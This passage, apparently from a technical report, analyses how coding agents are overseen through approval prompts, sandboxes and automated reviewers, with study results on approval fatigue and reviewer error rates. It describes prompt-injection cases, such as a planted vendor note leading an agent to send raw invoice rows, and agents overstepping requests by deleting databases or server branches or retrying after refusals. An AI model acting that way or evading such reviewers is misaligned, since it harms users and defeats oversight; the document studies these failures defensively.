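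YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's interruptions without reducing the number of tasks it completed. Codex's sandbox interrupted users just as rarely, though the agent often had to run a command twice, first inside the sandbox and then outside it. The count for YoloFS leaves out the final review, which may be the most demanding part of the user's job. "Don't ask again" was also selected whenever possible in the test, so a cautious user would probably see more prompts.

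### Actions that can't be taken back

YoloFS can stage changes to files but not requests to other computers, so it could not have reversed the PocketOS deletion, which happened on Railway's servers. It might have prompted for permission before the agent read the token, but only if a rule covered that file, because by default YoloFS doesn't prompt for files inside the project.

Whether an action can be undone depends on who controls the result. The table gives some typical cases.

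| Action | Can the user undo it? | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Editing or deleting a local file | Yes, if the original still exists | Staging, snapshots or a backup |
| Deleting a cloud database | Only with a recovery window or a separate backup | Delayed deletion and a backup the agent can't reach |
| Publishing code to a shared repository | Partly, because others may already have copied or run it | A separate branch and a review before release |
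| Sending an email | No, once it has reached someone else's mailbox | A draft, or a fixed list of recipients |
| Making a payment | Not reliably, because a refund may depend on the bank or the recipient | Limits on payee and amount, or approval beforehand |
| Leaking a password | No, though the user can replace the password | Keeping the password out of the agent's reach |

Saving an email as a draft is a form of staging, but it limits the agent more than staging a file does. After changing a staged file, the agent can run tests on the new version and keep working as if the change were permanent. An unsent email gets no reply, so an agent that needs a supplier's answer has to stop until someone sends the message.

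A short delay before an email or payment is sent gives the user time to cancel it without making the agent wait for approval. But if nobody checks during the delay, the action goes ahead, and restoring a snapshot of the agent's computer can't recall the message or return the money.

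## Asking a person to approve an action

For actions that nobody can undo, such as payments, many developers have the agent ask a person first. The harness shows an approval prompt, and the person has to notice if the action is wrong. The tests of Prudentia assumed that users approve only legitimate requests. But real people often approved harmful requests that researchers showed them.

How often that happens depends partly on which actions trigger a prompt, what the person sees, what the approval covers, and how many prompts there are.

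### Current practice

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) used public documentation to survey 21 agent products and development frameworks as of April 2026. Fifteen could pause a running agent to ask for approval. The table gives examples of how they handled each choice.

| Design choice | Examples from the survey |
|---|---|
| What triggers a prompt | Nearly every action (Claude Code's manual mode), or only actions that would leave the sandbox (Codex) |
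| What the person sees | A bare question (ChatGPT Actions), the text of a command (Claude Code), the changed lines of a file (Claude Code) or a plan (Devin) |
| What the approval covers | One action (ChatGPT Actions), the rest of the session (Copilot CLI) or all similar actions from then on (Claude Code's "always allow") |
| How to reduce prompts | Approve sandboxed actions automatically (Codex), approve a whole plan (Devin) or skip approval altogether (Cursor's Auto-Run) |

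Most prompts cover a single command and show only its text. Products show more informative displays for file edits and plans, but they request approval for these less often. Each common way of reducing prompts also has a drawback. "Always allow" permanently widens what the agent may do, and automatic approval inside a sandbox is only as safe as the sandbox's settings. A research system called RTBAS requests approval only for actions it classifies as risky. It reportedly stopped every targeted attack in its tests with a 2% loss of utility, but Wang and colleagues found no product that had adopted it.

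They also reported that no deployed system trusted a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe. That no longer describes the field well. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, new interactive sessions of Claude Code in the terminal and in the editor VS Code now start in auto mode, where a second model, instead of the user, reviews actions. Manual mode still prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network.

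Wang and colleagues argue that human participation will remain necessary because only users know what they want, and no model can recover a preference that nobody expressed. This is a good reason to ask people what they intend, but it doesn't show that they are good at spotting a dangerous command among dozens of routine ones.

### Deciding when to ask

A harness that asks about everything wastes the user's attention, so it needs a rule for choosing. Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files, bases its rule on whether an action can be undone. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe how it works:

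1. The developer labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, clicking a button may be, and scrolling a page never is.
2. The harness runs actions with the "never" label immediately and asks the user about those with the "always" label.
3. For actions with the "maybe" label, a language model judges whether the user needs to approve them.

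This saves the user's attention for actions that staging and snapshots can't repair. But the same type of action, a click, can open the next page of search results or place an order, so the model has to make many of the difficult decisions. Whether an action is reversible can also depend on the interface used. At Railway, only the dashboard had a recovery window, so a single label for "delete volume" would have been wrong for either the dashboard or the API.

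Twelve people tried Magentic-UI for an hour each. Half thought the agent didn't need approval to put an item in a shopping cart, two thought it asked for the right number of approvals, and two preferred more approvals than were strictly necessary. Participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. Three found it excessive to have to approve a revised plan when they had requested the revision themselves. Four wanted a third option besides approving or refusing. These are opinions from a small group that was mostly familiar with agents already, and the study did not test whether participants would catch a harmful action.

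A rule that prompts the user only when an agent tries to act outside a sandbox or folder won't catch unrequested actions inside it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, an October 2026 study of software practitioners, several participants described agents that did more than they had been asked to do while staying inside the permitted workspace.

A harness also shouldn't skip a prompt because the agent claims that the user requested the action, since a hijacked agent can make the same claim. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) concludes that the agent's own account of where a call came from is not a reliable reason to skip approval.

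### An invoice that looks safe to send

Even a prompt about the right action can leave out the information needed to judge it. Among the 290 file incidents and weaknesses that Zhong and colleagues studied, 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on files. For example, approving a routine-looking prompt to run a project's setup script lets every line of the script run. At PocketOS, a reviewer would not have learned from the text of the delete request that the backups were in the same volume.

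Sometimes no description of the action is enough, because the problem lies in an earlier step. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give this example:

1. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor summary totals only.
2. The agent reads a vendor's note that contains a planted instruction, and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
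3. The agent asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

The user allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The request violates the user's instruction only because of what the agent put into the file in step 2.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It shows the user's original restriction word for word, along with the exact tool, file and recipient. A statement above the buttons connects the pending action with its history. For example, it tells the reviewer that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that the agent proposes to send it to the auditor. The screen doesn't call this a violation, so the reviewer has to compare the statement with the restriction. The reviewer can also open the recorded events behind the statement.

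Software outside the agent writes the statement. A recorder logs each call with its real arguments and ignores the agent's description of what it did. A tracker then follows where each file came from. If L(z) is the set of sources from which file z derives, and the agent writes a new file z′ after reading z₁ to zₖ, the tracker ensures that

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ).

The new file's record therefore includes every input the agent used to make it, along with those inputs' own sources, even if some of the inputs contributed nothing. This keeps sensitive sources in the record, but the record doesn't always show what the agent did with them. A file of totals derives from the raw rows just as a copy does, so the reviewer may have to open the events to see whether the agent added the rows up or copied them.

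### Testing four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each one of four approval screens. Everyone judged twelve requests, half of them harmful, which made 960 decisions in total. For the invoice, the screens would show the following:

- The conventional prompt briefly describes the action, such as sending a report to the auditor.
- The prompt with exact arguments names the tool, the file and the recipient.
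- The chronological log adds the user's restriction and every earlier event in order, including the selection of the raw rows.
- The ledger contains the same facts as the log but connects the relevant ones.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
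| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The rate of harmful approvals was 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt, but the median decision took more than twice as long.

It is less clear whether arranging the facts helped. People approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability under their model, runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the ledger may not have reduced harmful approvals at all. Only 20 people used each screen, and the researchers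 did not register their analysis in advance. When violations depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 with each screen.

Real reviewers would probably do worse on any of these screens, because half of the requests in the study were harmful and participants had reason to suspect each one. The statements in the study were also correct. In a separate test without participants, the monitoring software flagged 107 of 120 violations, so some would never have appeared on the reviewer's screen. A confident but wrong statement could make a reviewer less careful, but Hossain and colleagues haven't tested this yet.

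The same software can block violations without asking anyone. With one small agent, automatic blocking reduced malicious runs that ended in an unauthorised action from 52 to 6 of 120, but it also reduced completed legitimate tasks from 104 to 100 of 120. The researchers suggest that software should decide the cases it can and that people should review those where evidence is missing.

### Binding the approval to the action

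Suppose report.csv contains only totals when the user approves sending it. Before the harness sends the file, the agent overwrites it with the raw rows. The file name and recipient still match what the user saw, so a harness that checks only those would send data the user didn't approve.

An approval has to cover the exact arguments that the harness will execute, including the contents of any attachment. The harness can compute a fingerprint of the arguments and attachments when it shows the approval prompt, and again just before the call runs. If the fingerprints differ, it has to ask again. The harness should also take the prompt's text from the pending call, because an agent's summary might leave out important details.

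Binding approvals doesn't seem to interfere with ordinary work. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, agents completed all 97 of AgentDojo's harmless tasks under every design that bound approvals in this way, with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. Simulated approvers answered the prompts, so the result covers the mechanism but not how people would respond to it. A command that exactly matches the approved one can still do more than its text suggests, for instance by starting other programs. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, found that a binding token eliminated some kinds of mismatch but left others almost unchanged.

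A refusal, like an approval, can apply to only one request. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another way to do the task after a user refuses a request, so the user may be asked again to approve much the same thing. A harness can lock the agent out after several refusals. This limits the number of attempts an attacker gets, but the user can still mistakenly approve any of them.

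### Standing permissions

Clicking "always allow" approves future calls that nobody has seen, rather than binding the approval to one call. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, as of June 2026. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter rule is hardly narrower, because a Python program can do most of what a shell command can.

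It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of users with rules, about 24% of all users have a very broad rule. The share of users with rules was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. 62% of users had either used a mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

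These permissions tend only to grow. Wang and colleagues found only two systems, OpenClaw and Cursor's administrator controls, that supported any way of narrowing them. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules until the user switches to another mode.

A harness could instead learn from the user's past decisions. Wang and colleagues cite AutoPermissions, a research system that predicts with 85.1% accuracy whether a user will approve a request. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than preference. A system trained on those approvals could therefore allow actions that the user would have rejected after reading the prompt.

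### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many approval prompts. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%. Most prompts are about harmless actions, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. If one prompt in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Testing whether people are paying attention requires showing them requests they should refuse.

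Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's automated reviewer.

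The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), and the automated reviewer blocked it in 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows from those figures.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

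The human testers added very little to the automated reviewer. They refused only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. If either the testers or the reviewer could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%). A second check helps most when it catches what the first one misses, but the testers mostly refused commands that the reviewer had also blocked.

People also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate did not change. Suppose that a session has 100 prompts, and ten dangerous ones are spread evenly through it. If the higher rate applies to the first 50 prompts and the lower one to the rest, a person would on average catch

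5 × 0.17 + 5 × 0.05 = 1.1

of the ten. At a constant 89%, the automated reviewer would catch 8.9. If the session had only one dangerous prompt, at a random position, the person would have an 11% chance of catching it. These are rough estimates, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, and someone who had just caught one would probably read the next prompts more carefully.

The calculation also suggests that fatigue explains only a small part of the problem. A person who kept the early rate throughout the session would still catch only 1.7 of the ten dangerous commands. Showing fewer prompts might prevent the decline, but testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

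### How far the study can be trusted

With this many testers, random variation would shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. The test conditions matter more. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and it was fairly reasonable for them to assume that a command in a test environment couldn't hurt anyone. A developer who sees a command that would delete their own database has a much stronger reason to refuse it. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

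The decline over a session is also harder to interpret than the overall rate. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the command late, or whether the vendor chose the command's position at random. People who click quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt more often than people who read each one.

Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it published the results when it made auto mode the default. The study does not report how often auto mode blocked harmless commands, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. It also used clearly dangerous commands, whereas many real cases are unclear. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark of deliberately ambiguous prompts on which automated permission systems missed some actions that went too far. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues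 (2026) independently tested auto mode on similarly ambiguous tasks.

In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) writes that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that auto mode is a better solution than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

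Anthropic also examined real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

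This avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode. People who approve actions manually may do riskier work, or the safety systems may flag different kinds of session in the two modes. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm across all sessions.

The 89% may well be lower in an independent test, and developers working on their own code may refuse more than 13.6%. But both figures would have to change a lot for people to do better on obvious dangers. We know much less about requests that only the user can judge, such as those that depend on whether an old-looking file is still needed.

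### Fewer and larger decisions

Before a larger job, Claude Code can present a plan for approval. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. One explanation is that people pay more attention when they make a few decisions about things that matter to them. A plan describes the work in terms the user understands, and it arrives before the user has started doing something else. If this explanation is right, developers could replace many small prompts with one decision about the whole task.

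The figures don't prove this, because people reject plans and commands for different reasons. Someone might reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as using the wrong library or skipping a feature. In the Magentic-UI study, seven of the twelve participants edited plans, usually to add their own preferences. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands are dangerous. To compare the two fairly, researchers would have to put a dangerous step into a plan and count how many people noticed it. Anthropic's study tested only individual commands.

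A plan can also leave out the detail a person needs to judge it. "Clean up the old storage" sounds sensible whether the agent is about to delete a test volume or the production database. Devin, a coding agent, partly deals with this by asking the user to approve the plan and then the finished code changes. The second review works for code because the user can still reject the changes, but it would come too late for a payment the agent had already sent.

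Fewer prompts leave more time for each one. At the median times Hossain and colleagues measured, answering 100 conventional prompts would take about 27 minutes, and answering 100 ledger screens would take about 55. Few developers would accept ledger screens for routine file edits, but half a minute is a reasonable time to spend checking a payment or a change to a production database.

*Approve What, Exactly?* simulated ten-task sessions in which each approval prompt made the user more likely to approve the next one. Asking less often helped only when the remaining prompts covered the harmful actions. The best policy depended on how quickly the simulated users tired, and the researchers had to assume that rate.

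Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though its own testers missed most of the dangerous commands. The advice could be right, since an engineer who approves one change a day to a system they know well is in a very different position from a paid tester on their fiftieth prompt. Neither Anthropic's study nor the ledger experiment tested engineers like this.

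## Letting a second model approve or block an action

In Anthropic's study, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the obviously dangerous commands. It also has to make harder judgements, such as whether a user who asked for a clean-up wanted a particular branch deleted. Most of the published evidence on automated reviewers comes from two commercial ones, auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex.

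### How auto mode handles a tool call

Suppose a user tells Claude Code to "clean up old branches" of a code repository. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent with this request listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by matching a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Anthropic describes how auto mode deals with such a task:

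1. The harness runs tools that only read or search without a review, along with commands that the user has allowed through a narrow permission rule.
2. It also skips the review for edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control.
3. It sends everything else to the reviewer, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. A fast first stage answers yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to block when in doubt. Most actions pass at this point.
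4. If the first stage flags the delete command, the model reads the same input again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If the second stage also blocks the command, the agent gets the refusal and the reason as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in the session, the harness stops the agent and turns to the user. If the session has no user to ask, the harness ends it.

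The reviewer follows written rules, which Anthropic's documentation divides into four tiers. Hard-deny rules, such as the one against sending data to outsiders, apply whatever the user says. Soft-deny rules block destructive actions unless a listed exception applies or the user explicitly requests the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the shared history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

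Even the hard-deny rules are sentences that a model reads, so they are prompt-level measures. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends an ordinary permission rule, which the harness checks before it consults the reviewer. The harness also applies narrow rules that allow a command first, so a dangerous argument can get through without review. Users can close this gap by sending nearly all shell commands to the reviewer, but this makes the agent slower.

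The reviewer also reads the project's CLAUDE.md file, so a line such as "never force push" affects both the agent and the reviewer. It ignores auto-mode rules in the repository's own settings files, because a downloaded project could otherwise come with its own exceptions.

### Hiding the agent's words and the tool results

The reviewer's transcript contains the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the text the agent wrote about those calls, since the agent might justify an action by citing the user's earlier approval of a similar one. It also removes the tool results, where planted instructions usually arrive. If a file contains an instruction to send the project's secrets to a web address, the reviewer never sees that instruction, but it can still block the call because the user didn't ask for the secrets to be sent.

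The disadvantage is that the reviewing model often can't check where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewing model can't tell whether the agent found the ID in a query or invented it.

Anthropic also tested showing the reviewer different parts of the transcript. Adding the agent's text and the tool results made the reviewer worse on a test set of overeager actions, possibly because a shorter transcript is easier to read. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly requested. According to Anthropic's August 2026 post, the company has since given the reviewer a few selected facts, including whether the repository receiving a push is public and whether there is uncommitted work that a git command could discard.

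Subagents need extra checks, because a reviewer inside a subagent's session would treat the main agent's instructions as the user's request. Auto mode reviews the task when the main agent hands it over and can refuse it then. When the subagent finishes, the reviewer checks everything the subagent did, in case hostile text hijacked it. At that point the reviewer can only attach a warning to the results.

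### Auto-review at the sandbox boundary

Codex runs the agent in a sandbox and reviews only the actions the sandbox would block. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that when a command needs to leave the sandbox, the harness sends the request to a second Codex agent instead of a person. The second agent can run read-only checks, though it rarely does.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and tool calls that would otherwise need a person's approval |
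| Agent's visible messages | Removed | Included |
| Tool results | Removed | Included where relevant |
| Stops after | 3 refusals in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn |

Auto-review can find out where a job number came from, but an instruction planted in a tool result can also reach the reviewer. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer checks the retry and can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

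Most of the reduction in prompts to the user comes from the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

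The snapshot doesn't show how many of the approved actions were harmful, or whether the seven refusals were right. Auto-review also doesn't check the agent's actions inside the sandbox, and auto mode similarly doesn't check edits inside the project.

### The first published error rates

Both companies tested their own reviewers in early 2026. OpenAI reported that its reviewer's recall, the share of dangerous actions it refused, was 90.3% for overeager actions and 99.3% for prompt injection. The table converts these figures to false-negative rates.

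| Reviewer | Test set | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 0.4% of harmless calls blocked |
| Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% allowed |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% allowed |
| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% allowed |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% allowed |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", because it comes from actions that agents really attempted. It is also the least precise. Seventeen per cent of 52 is nine actions. A standard way to calculate a 95% interval for a proportion *p* from *n* cases is Wilson's formula, with *z* = 1.96:

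(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 9/52 and *n* = 52, the interval is about 9% to 30%. The same formula gives 4.4% to 7.3% for the synthetic leaks. The engineers also used the 52 actions to tune the first stage, so new cases could be harder.

Adding the second stage reduced false alarms but let more overeager actions through. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of overeager actions. With both stages, those rates were 0.4% and 17%. Even at 0.4%, a session with 200 harmless calls would have about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. Users can put up with this because the agent usually needs only one retry after a false alarm.

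OpenAI's 99.3% figure covers injections that try to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. Including attacks that delete or tamper with data lowers it to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues write that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. They may be right, but they are in effect questioning the test's labels after seeing the score.

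The figures don't show which reviewer is better. OpenAI's dangerous cases were synthetic, it didn't publish how many there were, and its reviewer handles only actions that the sandbox has already stopped.

### Outside tests paid for or arranged by Anthropic

Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, in a two-week pilot. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, and Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

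Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The shared attacks may make this look slightly too good, because Anthropic had worked on them directly. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one would miss about

0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02 = 7.8%.

Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks, at least when the same team designs them.

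Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in Claude Code and Codex, using the versions available on 17 July 2026. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each and did not share the scenarios with Anthropic. A successful attack would, for example, have leaked sensitive data or committed financial fraud. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Agent | Without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
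|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is very weak evidence about auto mode, because the models resisted almost every attempt by themselves and left the reviewer and the injection warnings hardly anything to stop. If the 0.09% is an average over the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts.

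Codex's improvement is much larger, from 137 successes in 720 attempts to 42. It can't all be attributed to the reviewer either, because the comparison mode, Full Access, also turns off the sandbox.

The comparison between the two companies is also weaker than it looks in the table. Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older Anthropic model that wasn't in the results. This could have made the test harder for the newer Claude models, if attacks that work on one Claude model tend to work on others, or easier, if Anthropic had already fixed the weaknesses of Opus 4.7. Nobody adapted the attacks to the reviewers. All the agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without the safeguards in the companies' own browser products. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review by the time the results came out.

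We also learn less from ten runs of one scenario than we would from ten different scenarios. Even for a random sample of 72 attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports attacks that succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode and Codex in Auto-review without any unusual configuration.

### Recognising the danger and misjudging consent

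The 17% is a different problem because no attacker was involved. Anthropic examined the actions its reviewer had wrongly allowed and found that in most of them the reviewer had detected the danger, such as a deletion or a force-push, but had then treated something in the conversation as permission. A user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the reviewer treated this as consent to a force-push. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that approval as covering the next one.

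Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the reviewer's prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A stricter reading of consent would stop the force-push, but it would also block actions that the user intended and described loosely. The hard-deny rules avoid the problem for data leaks by making consent irrelevant. Deletion is harder to add to those rules because people often want an agent to delete things.

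Models that grade agents after the fact can also read permission too broadly. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) used model judges in a benchmark of whether agents stay within their authority. The judges agreed with a human on 97% of authorisation judgements in a validation sample. In one disagreement, the judge treated contextual information as permission, while the human read the permission more narrowly.

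### A stress test of ambiguous requests

Ji and colleagues, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, built a test around this difficulty. They wrote 128 requests to delete branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Some named an exact target, and others were as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Each simulated environment also contained similar items that the agent was not authorized to act on, such as another user's job. A fixed policy determined which targets each request covered.

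Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests in auto mode in early 2026 and attempted 253 actions that would change something.

| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the reviewer checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that skipped the review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

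Over a third of the actions never reached the reviewer. The simulated environments kept their lists of jobs and stored files inside the project folder. When an agent couldn't find the usual command to remove a stored file, it often edited the list instead, which auto mode allows without review. On a real cluster, editing a local list usually wouldn't cancel anything, so the test probably exaggerates this gap. But many teams keep their server settings in project files, and an edit there can take effect as soon as another program applies it.

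The reviewer also did badly on the actions it did check. It appeared to react more to how dangerous a command looked than to whether its target was authorised. For commands on production systems, for example, it blocked more unsafe actions, but its false-positive rate also rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. It can't look up who owns a job because it doesn't read tool results.

With auto mode, agents completed 32.8% of the tasks safely, compared with 29.7% when nothing reviewed their actions. The difference is four tasks out of 128, each run once, so it could easily be due to chance.

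As Ji and colleagues say, these rates aren't an estimate of how auto mode performs in ordinary work. They deliberately put forbidden targets next to permitted ones, whereas Anthropic's 52 actions came from normal use. Another model, Claude Opus, judged whether each action was safe, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. Anthropic has since changed the default reviewer from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, according to its documentation.

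Auto mode may make ambiguous requests unnecessarily hard to handle because, according to the same documentation, it encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. If a user says "clean up old branches", the agent could ask at the start whether that includes branches on the server, so the reviewer wouldn't have to guess.

### When the permission is written down

Reviewers can do much better if somebody has recorded exactly who may do what. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, gave reviewers the same action several times and changed only the evidence about permission. A refund, for instance, is allowed while an employee has delegated authority to issue it and forbidden after someone revokes that authority. Half the cases for each action are allowed, so a reviewer can't pass by learning that refunds are risky.

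The test covered eight configurations of open models and guardrails, but neither auto mode nor Auto-review. On 160 cases, the general model Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's open reviewer GPT-OSS Safeguard made no mistakes. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B let through 6 of the 80 forbidden actions and refused 15 of the 80 allowed ones. Qwen3Guard, a control that classifies content as safe or unsafe, let through 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. A filter for harmful content makes a poor permission check because an action can be unauthorised, as a refund might be, without its text being offensive or dangerous.

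The perfect scores suggest that the difficulty in Ji and colleagues' test came largely from working out what a vague request covers, and less from applying a clear permission. This is only a plausible reading, because the two studies used different models and tasks, but it fits Anthropic's account of its own misses. A company could therefore give the reviewer a record of who owns each job or branch, since user messages rarely contain that information.

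### Failed reviews and extra reviewers

The harness may also block an action because it can't read the reviewer's answer. Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to return a decision, the relevant policy requirements and the evidence in a structured format. The harness blocked all 80 forbidden actions, but the model had correctly refused only 22 of them. In the other 58 cases, the harness couldn't read the answer and blocked the action by default. The same fault stopped most of the 80 allowed actions, and only 10 went ahead.

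The researchers then forced the model to produce valid output. In the matching run, 71 allowed actions went ahead and, as before, no forbidden ones did. In later runs with more random sampling, up to six forbidden actions got through, so some of the earlier protection had come from the model's invalid output.

If a review malfunctions, blocking the action is safer than allowing it, and Claude Code does this by default. It also shows users whether the reviewer rejected the action or the review itself malfunctioned. A test that counts only blocked attacks would not distinguish the two.

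Requiring two reviewers to approve a request, instead of one, seems likely to catch more mistakes. Jing and colleagues tested this on 1,215 requests, 448 forbidden and 767 allowed, from public examples for two access-control systems. They took the correct answers from the systems' own software.

| Reviewers | Forbidden requests approved | Allowed requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
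| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 12 | 588 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard | 0 | 586 |
| Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 648 |

Adding Safeguard to Qwen3.5-27B prevented its one wrong approval but also blocked 171 legitimate requests. That might be worthwhile for large payments, but hardly for routine file access. Adding Qwen3.5-27B to the weaker Qwen3.5-9B prevented 260 wrong approvals and blocked only eight legitimate requests. But Qwen3.5-27B alone would have done better than the pair, making the same single mistake and approving 109 more legitimate requests.

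## Combining defences and testing the whole system

Most deployed agents have several kinds of defence. An online shop's customer-service agent, for example, might have rules in its prompt, a refund tool that rejects any sum above the price paid, a second model that reviews refunds and an employee who approves the large ones. A large wrong refund goes through only if all of them miss it. The chance of this depends on how often each defence fails and whether they fail on the same refunds.

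### What a second check adds

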